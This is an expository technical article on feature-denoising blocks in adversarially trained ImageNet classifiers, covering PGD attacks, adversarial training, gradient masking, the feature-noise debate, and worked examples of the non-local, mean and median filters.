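# Feature-denoising blocks in adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers

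## Adversarial attacks and adversarial training on ImageNet

Feature-denoising blocks are small filtering modules placed between the layers of an image classifier. They smooth its internal signals to make it harder to fool with doctored images. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) added four of these blocks to a large network and trained it on doctored images. They reported higher accuracy under attack than any earlier work on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Measuring how much the blocks contributed requires comparing this network with the same network trained the same way without them.

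### The networks

ImageNet holds about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. A convolutional network classifies a photograph by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces one channel of output, a grid of values called a feature map.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that adding layers to an ordinary network can increase its error. Their 34-layer network had an error rate of 28.5%, compared with 27.9% for the 18-layer one. To fix this, they introduced the residual network, or ResNet, in which a short group of layers computes only a correction F(x) to its input x. A skip connection carries x around the group unchanged, and the output is the sum, y = F(x) + x. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%.

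Most experiments on denoising blocks use ResNet-152. An initial convolution and a pooling step shrink a 224×224 image to 56×56 maps, which then pass through four stages, res2 to res5, containing 3, 8, 36 and 3 residual blocks. The maps shrink from stage to stage (56×56, 28×28, 14×14, 7×7) while the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048. Each residual block has three convolutions, so the stages account for 150 of the 152 layers.

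Every convolution feeds into a batch normalization step, which rescales each channel using a mean and a variance. During training, the network computes these from the mini-batch, the group of images it processes together. At test time, it uses averages stored during training. This difference has little effect in ordinary classification, but Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that normalization affects robustness when the training images are adversarial.

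### Adversarial examples and the PGD attack

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly, within a set limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. In nearly all of this work the limit is ε, the most that any pixel value may change on a scale of 0 to 255. At ε = 4/255, a pixel with the value 120 can range from 116 to 124; at 16/255, it can range from 104 to 136. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker may change all of them at once.

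Networks with ordinary training have almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an Inception v3, a convolutional network that classified 78.3% of unaltered images correctly (its clean accuracy). Its robust accuracy, the share it classified correctly under attack, was 5.5% at a perturbation limit of 4/255 and 0.7% at 16/255.

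To find such small changes, the attacker borrows the machinery of training. Training measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label y with a number, the loss L, and computes the gradient of L with respect to the network's weights θ. The same computation also yields the gradient with respect to the pixels, which tells the attacker whether to brighten or darken each one to make the loss grow. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, repeats this many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

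xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the nearest end of it. Take a pixel with a clean value of 120, a limit of 16/255 and a step size of 1. The attack usually begins at a random point inside the range, say 135. If the gradient at that pixel is positive, the first step raises it to 136. If the gradient is still positive, the second step gives 137, and the projection returns the pixel to 136. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient.

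PGD-10 means ten such steps and PGD-2000 means two thousand. More steps usually make a stronger attack. With very few steps, the step size matters too. Xie and colleagues used a step size of 1 for most of their tests at 16/255, but 1.6 for PGD-10, because ten steps of 1 cannot cover a distance of 16.

### White-box and transfer attacks

PGD requires gradients. In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute them through the whole defended network. An attacker without that access can run PGD on another network and submit the resulting images to the defended one. This transfer attack works because an image that fools one network often fools another.

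Transfer attacks are generally weaker than white-box attacks. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks. Transfer scores depend heavily on which networks the attacker uses. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) introduced a defense against transferred images that reached 66.6% accuracy on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow transferred images from a network trained against multi-step attacks, and the defense's accuracy fell to 47.1%. In their white-box test, its accuracy was 1.3%.

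### Training on attacks, and what it costs

Adversarial training means training the network on adversarial examples made afresh as training goes on. Mądry and colleagues put the goal as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ the average, over images x with labels y, of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where no entry of δ exceeds ε

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the change δ that most increases the network's loss on a given image. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under the worst change. The inner problem can't be solved exactly for a large network, so PGD is used to approximate the solution. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that this approximation is good. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, the runs ended at different points but with very similar loss values. Plain adversarial training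 applies this procedure to a standard network with no added blocks.

The extra computation in adversarial training comes from the inner loop. Each PGD step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. A training step with n attack steps therefore takes n + 1 passes, including one for the weight update. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training against PGD-30 takes 31 times as much computation as ordinary training. Xie and colleagues, who used PGD-30, needed about 52 hours on 128 GPUs to train a ResNet-152 without denoising blocks.

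Training on attacks with fewer steps would take less compute, but early attempts on ImageNet show that it can leave a network vulnerable to iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on one-step attacks. At 16/255, it classified 73.9% of images correctly under one-step attacks, close to its clean accuracy, but only 1.5% under an iterative attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* suggested that single-step training has a degenerate solution, in which the loss curves so sharply around each image that a linear estimate of it points the wrong way. One-step attacks rely on that estimate, so they fail even though images that fool the network still exist.

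Adversarial training can work with only a few PGD steps. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Robust accuracy under their strongest attack was 0% with one or two steps, 45.9% with four, and 46.1% with sixteen. On ImageNet at 16/255, using few steps worked less well for some training methods.

### One random target, or any wrong class

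An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. A random-targeted attack picks one wrong class at random and pushes the image toward it. In the PGD formula, the attacker replaces y with the target class and subtracts the gradient step instead of adding it. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the random-targeted attack is much harder, partly because a randomly chosen class is usually nothing like the object in the picture, and partly because some classes are nearly identical, which makes untargeted errors easy to cause.

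*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) lists pairs of classes that no one could tell apart by eye, including "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and "laptop" and "notebook". *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that for nearly 40% of images, human annotators picked another label at least as often as the official one. Many photographs also contain objects from several classes. For example, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that a desktop computer tends to appear with a monitor and a keyboard, and all three have separate classes. An untargeted attack on a picture of a laptop only has to change the network's prediction to "notebook". An attacker who chooses targets at random will draw "notebook" about once in a thousand tries, and will otherwise have to make the network predict a class such as "goldfish" or "church".

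Qin and colleagues measured both attacks on the same networks, using 1,000 validation images. A ResNet-152 with plain adversarial training at 4/255 fell from 69.2% clean accuracy to 39.7% under the untargeted attack, while the random-targeted attack produced its target class on only 0.5% of images. For a published network trained at 16/255, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 6.3% under the untargeted attack, and the random-targeted attack succeeded on 40% of images. The measures differ slightly, since an image can miss the target class and still be misclassified. A network can thus look fairly robust at 16/255 under random-targeted attacks but misclassify nearly all images under untargeted ones. Qin and colleagues also doubted that 16/255 was a sensible limit, because the altered images seemed to have parts of other objects laid over them, which is hard to reconcile with an imperceptible change.

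In 2018, researchers disagreed about whether to test ImageNet defenses with targeted or untargeted attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, preferred random targets for evaluating attacks, because an untargeted attack can succeed by making a classifier mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman, which may not mean much. They added that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. Kannan and colleagues cited the preference for targets and used only targeted attacks in both training and testing. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, objected that the advice was about evaluating attacks and did not justify a claim of security, since a defense that works only against random targets is weaker. That objection seems right. Random targets are a legitimate way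 to compare two networks if both face them, but an advantage found that way may not hold under an untargeted attack.

### Gradient masking and adversarial logit pairing

A low success rate for PGD can mean that few adversarial examples exist, or that PGD failed to find them. In the second case, called gradient masking, the defense deprives the attacker of useful gradients, but the images that would fool the network still exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking, of which they broke six completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on it.

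They also described signs that a model's gradients are probably misleading, such as one-step attacks beating iterative attacks or transfer attacks beating white-box attacks. An attack with no limit on ε should succeed every time. Another check is to give PGD more steps and see whether accuracy keeps dropping.

Adversarial logit pairing, the method of Kannan and colleagues, failed that check. The method trains on a mixture of clean and adversarial images and penalizes any difference between the logits of a clean image and those of its adversarial version. Logits are the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. On ImageNet at 16/255, with targeted attacks of at most ten steps, an Inception v3 trained this way scored 27.9%, the record that Xie and colleagues set out to beat. Kannan and colleagues' PGD training without the penalty, also on a mixture of clean and adversarial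 images, scored 3.9%.

Engstrom and colleagues soon showed that the logit-pairing ImageNet model released by Kannan and colleagues was not robust to stronger attacks. Raising the number of steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 already cut accuracy significantly. With their own PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps with random targets, accuracy fell to 0.6% and the attack reached its target class on 98.6% of images. Under an untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%. Their plots showed that the loss surface around individual test images was sometimes bumpier than that of an undefended network, so PGD needed more steps to succeed. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) describes the same problem.

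Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from different models, which they had not released. Xie and Yuille partly resolved this by training a new network with the original settings, apart from a trivial difference in the number of GPUs. Their ResNet-101, which is shallower than ResNet-152, scored 38.1% under PGD-10 and 2.1% under PGD-2000. The original settings therefore did produce a good score against ten attack steps, but very little robustness to a longer attack.

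Changing the settings one at a time showed that the number of attack steps in training mattered most. A ResNet-152 with logit pairing scored 47.3% under PGD-10 when trained against ten-step attacks and 48.8% when trained against thirty-step attacks. But under PGD-2000, the ten-step model scored 3.3% and the thirty-step model scored 23.0%.

Xie and colleagues kept the earlier protocol of random targets at 16/255 for their white-box tests of denoising blocks, but ran PGD for up to 2,000 steps. AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, has since become the standard benchmark, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025). The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks ImageNet classifiers by their AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used this ranking to choose its models. The leaderboard scores cannot be compared with the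 2018 figures because the per-pixel limit and the attack both differ.

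## The claim that attacks appear as noise inside the network

Denoising blocks are based on Xie and colleagues' argument that each layer of a network enlarges an attacker's tiny change to the pixels of an image. In the middle of the network, feature maps become active in places where the image shows nothing relevant, and these false activations can overwhelm the true ones. Xie and colleagues called this feature noise and proposed removing it with filters originally designed for grainy photographs.

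### Error amplification

The idea that the change grows inside the network came partly from an attempt to clean the image. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a second network to undo the attacker's change before an Inception v3 classified the image. Their first two denoisers learned to match the clean image pixel by pixel. On images attacked at 16/255, the one that removed more pixel error cut the average from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The cruder one left an average error of 0.0360 and raised accuracy to 36.7%.

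To explain this mismatch, Liao and colleagues followed the remaining error through the classifier. For each layer l they computed

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where f_l(x) is the layer's output for the clean image, f_l(x′) is its output for the altered one, and the bars mean the sum of absolute values. An E_l of 0.1 means that the changes add up to a tenth of the layer's total activity. They averaged the results over 30 attacked images. After pixel denoising the error started small, then grew from layer to layer until it nearly matched that of images with no denoising at all. They called this the error amplification effect.

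The same measurement on images with Gaussian noise gave a far lower error at the top layer, so the network doesn't amplify every disturbance this way. The growth in error depends on the attacker choosing the change carefully, which makes "noise" a slightly odd word for it.

To fix this, they trained the denoiser with a loss that compared the classifier's high-level outputs for the denoised and clean images instead of comparing pixels. These outputs came from either the last convolutional layer or the logits. Using the logits raised accuracy on the same attacked images to 69.2% and brought the error at the top layer close to the level for Gaussian noise. A denoiser of this family won the 2017 competition on adversarial defenses. Liao and colleagues described these attacks as white-box, but they had computed them on the classifier without the denoiser, so the attacker never had gradients through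 the whole defense.

The guided denoiser's output images had more pixel noise than the attacked images it received. It removed some of the attacker's change and added a helpful perturbation of its own. The experiment is good evidence that errors in the high layers decide the classification, but weaker evidence for smoothing, since the denoiser that worked did not smooth the images.

Later measurements also complicate the picture of steady growth. Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, compared feature maps of 1,000 clean and attacked images in five networks. They used Euclidean distance, which depends on the size of the change, and cosine distance, which depends only on its direction. Through the convolutional layers the Euclidean distance stayed small, while the cosine distance rose or fluctuated. In the last layer the pattern reversed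 in four of the five networks. Whether the perturbation "grows" therefore depends on the choice of distance. (Their Euclidean distance was divided by the number of values in the layer and not by the layer's activity, so it doesn't directly contradict Liao and colleagues.)

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured how much a change to an image is amplified from one layer to the next, across 12 combinations of datasets and networks. They recorded the range of amplification for harmless changes such as cropping and flipping. At least one step between layers exceeded that range for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest step accounted for 70% of the summed amplification, so by this measure the change seems to grow in a few jumps.

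### The pictures

Xie and colleagues' evidence for feature noise is visual. They gave a ResNet-50 trained on clean images pairs of images, each with a clean version and one attacked with a maximum perturbation of 16/255, and displayed the feature maps from the same channel of a res3 block. One image shows a digital clock, which the network mistakes for a space heater after the attack. The clean feature map is active mainly around informative parts of the image, while the attacked one is also active across irrelevant regions. Several other pairs show the same pattern.

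Xie and colleagues' second set of pictures comes from a ResNet-50 with denoising blocks, trained on attacked images. It shows feature maps of attacked images immediately before and after the filter. Much of the scattered activity disappears after filtering, and what remains is concentrated on meaningful content.

These pictures show that such activity exists and that the filter can suppress it, but not how common it is. Xie and colleagues chose the first map at random and described the examples as typical, but they didn't report how many of a res3 block's 512 channels look like this. The pictures also don't show that the scattered activity causes the wrong answer. Other channels, whose maps look clean, might cause it instead.

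The two sets also leave out the most useful comparison, a network with adversarial training but no blocks, which would show how much noise the training leaves for a filter to remove. One network had ordinary training and no blocks, and the other had both adversarial training and blocks. Even if that third network were included, a smoothing filter would make almost any map look smoother, whether it removed noise or signal. The block also adds its unfiltered input back after filtering, so the "after" pictures don't show what the next layer receives.

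*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) found that attacks promote some activations and suppress others, and that this effect is strongly associated with the image regions that identify a class. This finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that attacks mostly scatter false activity over the background.

### Why the noise is hard to measure

Xie and colleagues conceded that they could easily see the noise but had difficulty measuring it. They found no simple way to compare noise levels between networks with different architectures or training methods. For example, adding a denoising block and training the whole network tends to change the size and distribution of all its features.

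Suppose a layer has two channels with clean values of 10 and 1, and an attack changes each by 1. By Liao and colleagues' formula, the error is 2/11, or 18%. If the second channel is multiplied by ten and the next layer's weights for it are divided by ten, the network computes exactly what it did before, but the clean values are now 10 and 10, the changes are 1 and 10, and the error is 11/20, or 55%. Dividing by total activity corrects for a rescaling of the whole layer, but not for one that differs between channels. If a network with blocks scored lower on E_l than one without them, the reason could be less noise or merely different scaling.

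Xie and Yuille later provided indirect numerical evidence from a single network. They trained a ResNet-152 on clean and attacked images, using the same convolutional filters for both but separate batch normalization layers. In 20 randomly sampled channels of a res3 block, the attacked images produced larger running means and variances, the averages that batch normalization stores during training. Xie and Yuille considered this consistent with noisy features.

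The result is consistent, and sharing the filters removes much of the scaling problem. Some of the problem remains because the earlier layers also normalized the two kinds of image separately. More importantly, a larger mean and variance indicate stronger and more variable activity, but they don't show whether that activity is random. A pattern that strongly resembled the wrong class could also raise both numbers.

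### Predictive patterns instead of noise

Five months after the denoising paper, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the attacker's changes carry real information about classes. In their framework a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

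E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label in ordinary images, but an attacker can make it misleading with a small change to the image. It might be a faint texture that occurs more often in pictures of cats, but that an attacker can add to a picture of a dog. Ordinary training favors any feature that predicts the label, so the network learns both robust and non-robust features.

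They tested this by training a network on images that look mislabeled. They took a training image, say of a dog, altered it slightly until a normally trained network classified it as a cat, and labeled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on unaltered images. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing about real cats.

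With randomly chosen target classes, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The same training on the original images gave 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. One loophole is that the alterations might have made the dogs look slightly like cats. A second version therefore gave each class a fixed target, so that every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would then classify real dogs as cats and do badly on the test. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet.

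This is much stronger evidence than the feature maps, because it tests whether the perturbation carries information instead of whether it looks orderly. But it doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cited a way to construct adversarial examples that don't use predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats such cases as a separate type, "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights.

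Some evidence also suggests that a perturbation made for one image carries little class information by itself. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) fed a VGG19 network images, perturbations and the sums of the two. The logits for an image-specific perturbation were only weakly correlated with those for the attacked image, much as with Gaussian noise. They concluded that such a perturbation forms features of the target class only in combination with its image, whereas universal perturbations, which are designed to work on many images, behaved like features even alone. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) used a different test and reached nearly the opposite ranking. They found that image-specific perturbations carried considerably more signal from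 which a new network could learn than universal ones did.

A more recent explanation attributes the noisy appearance to superposition: networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker pushes many unrelated features that all overlap with the target. If a hundred features each overlap with it by 0.05 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the target rises by 0.5. The result is not random, but it looks like noise because the features have nothing else in common, and the errors can compound from layer to layer. In small synthetic networks, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best perturbations from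 the overlaps, and PGD found perturbations in nearly the same directions (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97). They present this as a complement to the account of Ilyas and colleagues.

### What a smoothing filter should do

If the false activations are noise in the ordinary sense, they vary randomly from position to position, while a real object activates related positions together. Averaging should then remove much more noise than signal. Averaging independent noise over a 3×3 patch reduces its standard deviation to a third of the original.

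If the false activations are predictive patterns rather than noise, averaging does not reliably remove them. A pattern that covers many positions survives the filter, just as the true object does. Averaging may remove finer patterns, but the network was using them on clean images too, so clean accuracy should suffer. There is further reason for doubt because *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that the non-robust features of normally trained networks typically respond to small patterns entangled with larger, recognizable ones. Superposition poses a similar problem, since averaging over positions cannot separate features that overlap in the same channels.

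A filter could in principle help decide between these explanations, but Xie and colleagues used adversarial training for all of their own networks in the robustness tests, and the blocks learned together with the other layers. The layers before a filter can learn to produce signals that pass through it. Adversarial training also discourages the network from relying on non-robust features, with or without a filter. Higher robust accuracy would therefore fit either explanation. Xie and colleagues also found that clean accuracy was unchanged when they trained networks with blocks on clean images, but this would fit either explanation too, because the skip connection lets the network bypass the filter.

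Adversarial training cleans up features by itself. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) compared each channel's activity on clean and attacked images just before the final layer of a ResNet-18. With ordinary training, attacked images amplified channels that counted against the correct prediction. Adversarial training brought the activity for clean and attacked images closer together, though around 150 of the 512 channels remained much too active under attack. A spatial filter might not help with those channels, because averaging over positions does not remove an excess that is uniform across a channel.

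No one appears to have published a measurement of feature distortion in matched networks with and without the 2018 blocks. *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022) shows cleaner feature maps in a network with denoising layers, but it compares that network with an undefended ResNet-18, and the evidence is again pictures. The closest measurements come from Yoon and colleagues, who put a denoiser in front of the network. In a ResNet-50, it reduced the Euclidean distance between clean and attacked features by 20 to 30% for the larger perturbations, and accuracy under the stronger one-step attack rose from 33.8% to as much as 69.2%. In three other networks, the distance at the last layer barely fell and accuracy improved less. Yoon and colleagues made all of these attacks on a separate ResNet-18, so none of the perturbations was designed to get past the denoiser.

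## How a denoising block works

A denoising block takes the feature maps of one layer and returns maps of the same size, so it fits between any two layers of a network. Xie and colleagues built it from three steps. First, a filter replaces the values at each position with some kind of average over several positions. A 1×1 convolution, which works on one position at a time, then mixes the filtered channels. Finally, a skip connection adds the result to the block's unfiltered input:

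z_i = x_i + W y_i

Here x_i is the block's input at position i, a vector with one number per channel (256 numbers at the end of res2). The filter's output at that position is y_i, and W is the weight matrix of the 1×1 convolution. Xie and colleagues call the filter alone the denoising operation, and they tried four kinds: non-local means, bilateral, mean and median. They also used a null block, which has no filter, so y_i equals x_i, as a control for the extra parameters.

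### Non-local means

Non-local means began as a way to remove noise from photographs. Older filters averaged each pixel with its neighbors, which also blurred edges. In *A Non-Local Algorithm for Image Denoising*, Buades, Coll and Morel (2005) proposed averaging each pixel with pixels that resemble it, even distant ones. Repeated patterns and long edges provide many such pixels (Buades, Coll and Morel, 2011, *Non-Local Means Denoising*).

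A single noisy pixel is a poor guide to resemblance, so the method compares small patches around the two pixels. Pixel q gets this weight in the average for pixel p:

w(p, q) = exp(−max(d² − 2σ², 0) / h²)

where d² is the mean squared difference between the patches, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and h controls how quickly the weight falls. Two noisy copies of the same patch differ by about 2σ² on average, so patches closer than that get the full weight of 1.

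Xie and colleagues apply the same idea to feature maps:

y_i = (1/C) Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) x_j

The sum runs over every position j in the map, f sets the weight of each one, and C is a normalizing factor. The name "non-local" fits this version better than the original, in which Buades and colleagues searched only a window of 21×21 or 35×35 pixels to save computation. They conceded that "semi-local" would have been a better name. The block also compares single positions instead of patches, but each position's feature vector already summarizes a patch of the image.

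The filter comes in two forms. The Gaussian form sets

f(x_i, x_j) = exp(θ(x_i) · φ(x_j) / √d), with C = Σ_j f(x_i, x_j)

where θ and φ are two learned 1×1 convolutions, called embeddings, and d is the number of channels they produce. Dividing by C makes the weights add up to 1, an operation known as softmax. The dot-product form is simpler:

f(x_i, x_j) = x_i · x_j, with C = N

where N is the number of positions. These weights don't generally add up to 1. Xie and colleagues found that the dot-product form works well without embeddings, which leaves the filter itself with nothing to learn. They found embeddings essential in the Gaussian form.

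Neither the Gaussian nor the dot-product form of the filter uses a distance or an estimate of the noise level. With a distance, no position can match a pixel better than the pixel itself. But a dot product grows with the size of the vectors, so a position with very strong activations can get a large weight even if it is a poor match. In the Gaussian form, the learned embeddings have to compensate for this and also determine how sharply the filter separates similar from dissimilar positions.

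### The local filters

The other three filters look only at a 3×3 patch Ω(i) around position i. The bilateral filter keeps the formula for non-local means, in either form, but sums over that patch instead of the whole map:

y_i = (1/C) Σ_{j in Ω(i)} f(x_i, x_j) x_j

The classical bilateral filter for photographs also gives nearer pixels more weight. In this version, all nine positions compete on resemblance alone.

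The mean filter drops the resemblance too and gives every position in the patch the same weight:

y_i = (1/9) Σ_{j in Ω(i)} x_j

It smooths real structure as readily as noise, so Xie and colleagues expected it to do worse than the weighted averages and were somewhat surprised that it helped at all. The median filter sorts the nine values of each channel and takes the middle one:

y_i = median of x_j over j in Ω(i), separately for each channel

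Photographers' software uses it against isolated specks, because one extreme value cannot drag the median far. Networks have rarely included it.

### A worked example

Suppose a feature map has four positions and two channels, with the values (2, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2). The first three positions show the same object, and the fourth shows something else. The 1 in the third position is a stray value, so an ideal filter would return (2, 0) there.

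To simplify the arithmetic, θ and φ leave every vector unchanged in this example, so d = 2. The dot products of the third position with the four positions are 4, 4, 5 and 2. Dividing them by √2 and taking exponentials gives 16.9, 16.9, 34.3 and 4.1. Dividing each result by their sum gives the Gaussian weights in the table. For the mean and the median, the four positions are treated as the local patch.

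| Filter | Weights | Output at the third position | Second channel ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | (2, 1) | 0.50 |
| Non-local, Gaussian | 0.23, 0.23, 0.47, 0.06 | (1.89, 0.59) | 0.31 |
| Non-local, dot product | 1, 1, 1.25, 0.5 | (6.5, 2.25) | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.25 each | (1.5, 0.75) | 0.50 |
| Median | | (2, 0.5) | 0.25 |

The Gaussian filter removes about two fifths of the stray value and keeps 94% of the first channel. Most of the remaining stray value comes from the third position's own weight of 0.47. Buades and colleagues guarded against this by capping a pixel's own weight at the highest weight of any other pixel. The block has no such cap. A cap would have reduced the stray value to 0.46. The result also depends on scale. If every value in the map doubles, the third position's own weight rises to 0.89 and the filter does very little.

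The mean filter shrinks both channels by a quarter, so the stray value is still half the size of the true one. The median does best here and is also less affected by extreme values. If the fourth position changes from (0, 2) to (0, 10), the median is still (2, 0.5), while the mean becomes (1.5, 2.75). With the same change, the Gaussian filter returns (0.11, 9.48), almost a copy of the fourth position, because the large vector gets 95% of the weight. Trained embeddings might prevent this, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

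The dot-product filter more than doubles the stray value but more than triples the first channel, so the stray value becomes proportionally smaller. The output grows with the cube of the input, so doubling every value in the map would give (52, 18). Outputs this large would dominate the sum if they were added directly to x_i, so a later step has to rescale them.

### Self-attention and non-local networks

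The Gaussian form is close to self-attention, which Vaswani and colleagues made the basis of a machine-translation network in 2017. Self-attention gives each word in a sentence a new vector, a weighted average over all the words, with softmax weights computed from learned embeddings. Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Non-local Neural Networks*, recognized this as a form of non-local means and wrote a general version for images and video:

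y_i = (1/C) Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) g(x_j)

Here g is another learned embedding, g(x_j) = W_g x_j. A 1×1 convolution and a skip connection follow the average, as in Xie and colleagues' block. "Non-local Neural Networks" introduced this block to connect distant parts of a video, not to remove noise. In one of the paper's examples, the block links a ball in the first frame to the same ball in the last two frames.

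Wang and colleagues tested the block on Kinetics, a collection of videos showing 400 kinds of human action. A single block raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 71.8% to between 72.5% and 72.9%, depending on f. Because the choice of f made little difference, they attributed the gain to the non-local connections themselves.

Xie and colleagues dropped g and averaged x_j itself. Each filtered channel is then a smoothed version of the same channel in the input, which is why they could call the operation denoising. In the block as a whole, however, the change is smaller than it looks. Averaging is linear, so it makes no difference whether a matrix multiplies the vectors before or after it:

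W_z (1/C) Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) W_g x_j = (W_z W_g) (1/C) Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) x_j

W_z is the final 1×1 convolution in Wang and colleagues' block. The right-hand side is a denoising block with W = W_z W_g. The blocks still differ because W_g halves the number of channels, so W_z W_g can pass on at most half as many independent combinations of channels as an unrestricted W. With half-width embeddings θ and φ, both blocks have 2c² convolution weights for c channels.

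A Gaussian denoising block is very nearly a standard non-local block, so it could improve a classifier by bringing in context from elsewhere in the image, even if it removed no noise. Local filters help test this explanation. A mean over a 3×3 patch brings in almost no distant context, so a gain from it is harder to attribute to that context.

### The 1×1 convolution and the skip connection

Any filter that suppresses noise can also damage the signal, so Xie and colleagues added the skip connection to preserve it. The 1×1 convolution, trained with the rest of the network, sets the balance between filtered and unfiltered features. Removing the convolution considerably reduced accuracy under attack, and training failed without the skip connection.

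The skip connection also preserves the noise. In the worked example, if W leaves the Gaussian output unchanged, the block returns (2, 1) + (1.89, 0.59) = (3.89, 1.59). The stray value is 41% of the first channel, compared with 50% before the block and 31% after the filter alone. If W triples the filtered values, the stray value falls to 36% of the first channel. As long as W scales both channels equally, the block can approach the filter's 31% but cannot reach it.

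W can also have negative entries, in which case the block subtracts a smoothed map from the original and sharpens detail instead of denoising. Nothing in the training prevents this, and Xie and colleagues did not report whether their trained blocks smooth or sharpen. After training, the convolution also applies the same weights to every image, so it can't adjust the amount of filtering for each one.

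The released code contains details that the published description leaves out. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Attack*, include a lightly edited copy of it in their own project. There, θ and φ have half as many channels as the block's input, and the Gaussian filter divides by the square root of that smaller number. The 1×1 convolution has no bias term, and a batch normalization layer follows it, before the addition. The full block is therefore

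z_i = x_i + BN(W y_i)

The dot-product form needs rescaling, which the normalization layer provides. The layer corrects only the average scale over many images, so an image with unusually strong activations still produces a disproportionately large filtered term.

A scale parameter in the block starts at zero, so the block initially returns its input unchanged, and the filter contributes only as that parameter moves away from zero. Wang and colleagues started their blocks the same way so that they could insert one into an already trained network without disturbing it. The block's input comes directly from a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so the dot-product weights can't be negative without embeddings.

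### Placement and cost

By default, Xie and colleagues add four denoising blocks to a ResNet, one after the last residual block in each of res2, res3, res4 and res5. Non-local means computes a weight for every pair of positions, so most of its computation is in the early stages, where the feature maps are large. Most of the blocks' parameters are in the late stages, which have more channels.

| Stage | Positions | Channels | Pair weights per image | Weights in the 1×1 convolution |
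|---|---|---|---|---|
| res2 | 56×56 = 3,136 | 256 | 9,834,496 | 65,536 |
| res3 | 28×28 = 784 | 512 | 614,656 | 262,144 |
| res4 | 14×14 = 196 | 1,024 | 38,416 | 1,048,576 |
| res5 | 7×7 = 49 | 2,048 | 2,401 | 4,194,304 |

The four convolutions add about 5.6 million weights to a network that has roughly 60 million. The Gaussian version's embeddings add another 5.6 million. The null block therefore has as many weights as the mean, median and dot-product versions, but half as many as the Gaussian version, which gave the best results.

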